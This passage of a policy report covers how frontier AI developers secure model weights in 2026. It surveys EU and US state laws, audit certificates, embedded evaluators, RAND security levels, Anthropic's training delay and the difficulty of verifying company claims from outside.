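The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order changes, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation gives it access to the model, for example through an interface or the source code. This access helps measure dangerous abilities but would not show whether an intruder could reach the weights.

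At the end of August, EU regulators were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or taking unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of protection and provides for no routine inspections. If a company breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about following it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

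This gives a published promise legal force, which improves on a voluntary policy, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's separate compliance framework illustrates this concern, since a company can keep its ambitious goals in a separate document from its enforceable duties.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules also have a surprising gap. Developers must report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, only if it results in death or injury. A spy who quietly copied a model would probably cause neither for some time, so the state might not learn of the kind of theft that most worries security experts, even if the developer had discovered it.

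OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet both the Californian and European rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers only harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI will assess the legal framework at least once a year. If it finds it is not following the EU code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. OpenAI therefore still makes the first check on its own compliance, although a regulator can now follow up.

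| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duty on security | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Adequate protection, with stated attackers for those who sign the code | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general can seek penalties |
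| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety measures and report incidents | State authorities can seek penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Independent auditor |

Illinois is the only one of the three American states discussed here that requires regular independent audits. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. If they only compare the company's records with its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An audit that included attempts to access the model weights would be much more informative.

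The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. CNA reported that the federal government had separately settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests by the end of August.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into a national framework. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would also strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that has tested OpenAI's products. Zvi reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. A federal law could therefore extend the state requirements or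 replace them with weaker ones.

### Certificates and audits

Developers already hold some certificates from outside auditors. OpenAI's legal framework lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification among its checks on security. In a SOC 2 audit, a company describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm examines them against general criteria. A Type II audit also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 certifies that an organisation has a sound process for managing its security risks.

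Neither certificate requires a company to withstand an attacker of a particular strength. A payroll company can hold the same certificates as an AI developer, although few foreign intelligence services would spend $10 million to break into it. Companies also choose which systems are audited, so a certificate may cover the service that customers buy but leave out the clusters where researchers train unreleased models. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which of the company's systems each audit covers.

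Auditors also often check only a sample of records. Suppose 2 per cent of requests to read model weights went through without the required second approval. The table shows how likely an auditor is to see no violations in a random sample.

| Requests checked | Chance of finding no violations |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60% |
| 60 | 30% |
| 150 | 5% |

An auditor can use a small sample to show that a rule usually works. That is enough for many business purposes, but much less reassuring when a thief needs only one exception. A developer with central records could have software check every request, and the auditor could then test that software.

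Certificates are still useful. To get one, a company has to write down its controls and keep records, and the process can expose careless mistakes like those behind several of the 2026 incidents. A developer without certificates would be more worrying. But a certificate can't show whether a company could resist a state or only criminals.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access to the developer's systems and staff, much as an employee does. The evaluator could learn how often approvers refuse a request or how many exceptions remain open, which a certificate would not reveal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at frontier companies.

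Early reviews suggest that outsiders with good access find problems. METR and Redwood Research found some in their pilot review at OpenAI. METR has also published an independent review of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of August, Anthropic was planning a METR review of its own incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Outside review can also reveal weaknesses in a company's argument that readers would not see from its conclusion alone. According to Zvi, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

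But METR mainly studies how AI systems behave. Judging whether a spy could bribe a technician or bug a meeting room takes different experts, so a developer may need several kinds of evaluator. Each evaluator is another person who could leak a secret or lose control of an account. A few carefully vetted evaluators probably add little risk compared with hundreds of employees, but that risk is still a legitimate reason for developers to limit what evaluators can copy or take home.

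Keeping evaluators independent is a harder problem, because they have a reason to avoid embarrassing a company that can restrict their access or decline to invite them again. Anthropic has reduced this problem a little by giving its trust a say in who reviews its risk reports. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators could then criticise a company without losing the ability to inspect it.

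Outside raters don't depend on the company, but they have much less information. AI Lab Watch could judge OpenAI's framework only by its text. Raters can identify missing promises and vague wording this way, but their scores tend to favour companies that write good policies. A company with excellent but secret defences could score worse than one with poor defences and a detailed document.

### How secure are the leading developers?

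Thiergart, who works with security staff from several leading developers, placed most of those developers between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025. Attack Surface AI placed the industry at about SL3 in 2026. The two estimates are consistent with a year of progress, but neither is an audit, and neither source gives a score for each company.

A single number may also be misleading. Because the levels are cumulative, a developer with advanced hardware could still fall short of SL2 if one copy of the weights was on a laptop. An average across many controls would hide that gap. "About SL3" could describe a company that meets every SL3 requirement or one that meets most of them but has a serious gap.

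Anthropic has disclosed that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports. Amodei said that number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were. If one in a thousand could have helped an intruder reach model weights, there were at least 18 such weaknesses. If nearly all were minor, the number mostly reflects a thorough search. It does show that a company with a good reputation for security still had a great deal to repair in 2026.

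Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts that could access model weights or customer data, according to ITPro. RAND recommends this step. ITPro does not give the number of accounts before or after, so its report doesn't show how large the reduction was.

### Are they planning to reach a high enough level?

Some critics worry more about the companies' future security than about their current security. Anthropic recommends SL4 security once AI can automate the work of top research teams, but its own plan does not promise that level, so the company could fall short of its own standard when the danger is greatest. RAND's SL4 is meant to stop operations with about ten times the staff and budget of those that SL3 addresses.

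Anthropic replies that a careful developer acting alone would fall behind. It has made a second set of commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations. It adds that if the whole industry had credible rules, companies that followed them would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Each company would then have fewer attackers to plan for, though foreign states would remain a threat.

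The reply is stronger for measures that would stop a company's work than for those that would only make it more expensive. Air-gapping all research might make a company fall behind the leaders, but ordering better hardware or having an outside team test the approval system would not. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to promise SL4 unilaterally and still promise many of the steps towards it by specific dates.

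On 30 November 2026, Anthropic chose on its own to postpone the main training of its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

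He called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Accepting the delay is a real sacrifice, which makes Anthropic's claim to care about security more credible. But six weeks is far too short to design new chips or build shielded data centres, so the delay cannot by itself close the gap to SL4. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has made enough progress. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

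Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants enforceable standards for the whole industry, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. His proposal would require companies to assess security risks before training a new frontier model, and would let regulators stop the training if the risks were unacceptable. This would answer the objection about acting alone, at least among companies in countries that adopted the rules.

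### Why outsiders can verify so little

Developers keep the details of their defences secret because an intruder could use them. Anthropic says it described its planned controls only at a high level for this reason, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to shorten or redact what it publishes. SB 53 lets companies remove information from their public documents to protect their cybersecurity.

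Secrecy hides weak defences as well as strong ones. A company at SL2 and a company at SL4 could both truthfully write that they encrypt their weights, limit access and monitor their networks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the layers of protection the company intends to use, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release, but does not report how often each layer fails.

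Known incidents provide some independent evidence, but they are a biased sample because the public hears only about failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Anthropic found its July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its records. A company that searches carefully may therefore look worse than one that never searches. A year without reported thefts could mean that security was good, that thefts went undetected, or that the company did not disclose them.

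A trusted inspector could see the details and publish only a conclusion, such as the RAND level that a developer met on a certain date. Even this could help attackers by showing them which company was the easiest target. If a company failed, the inspector could tell the regulator immediately but give the company a fixed time to make repairs before the result was published. The public would then know less than the regulator for a few months, but much more than it knows now.

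Such an inspection would need an agreed standard and people qualified to test against it. RAND's experts disagreed about what the highest security levels require, and standards for AI data centres were still drafts in the summer of 2026. Inspectors could start with SL2 and SL3, where the experts agreed more and where most developers seem to be.
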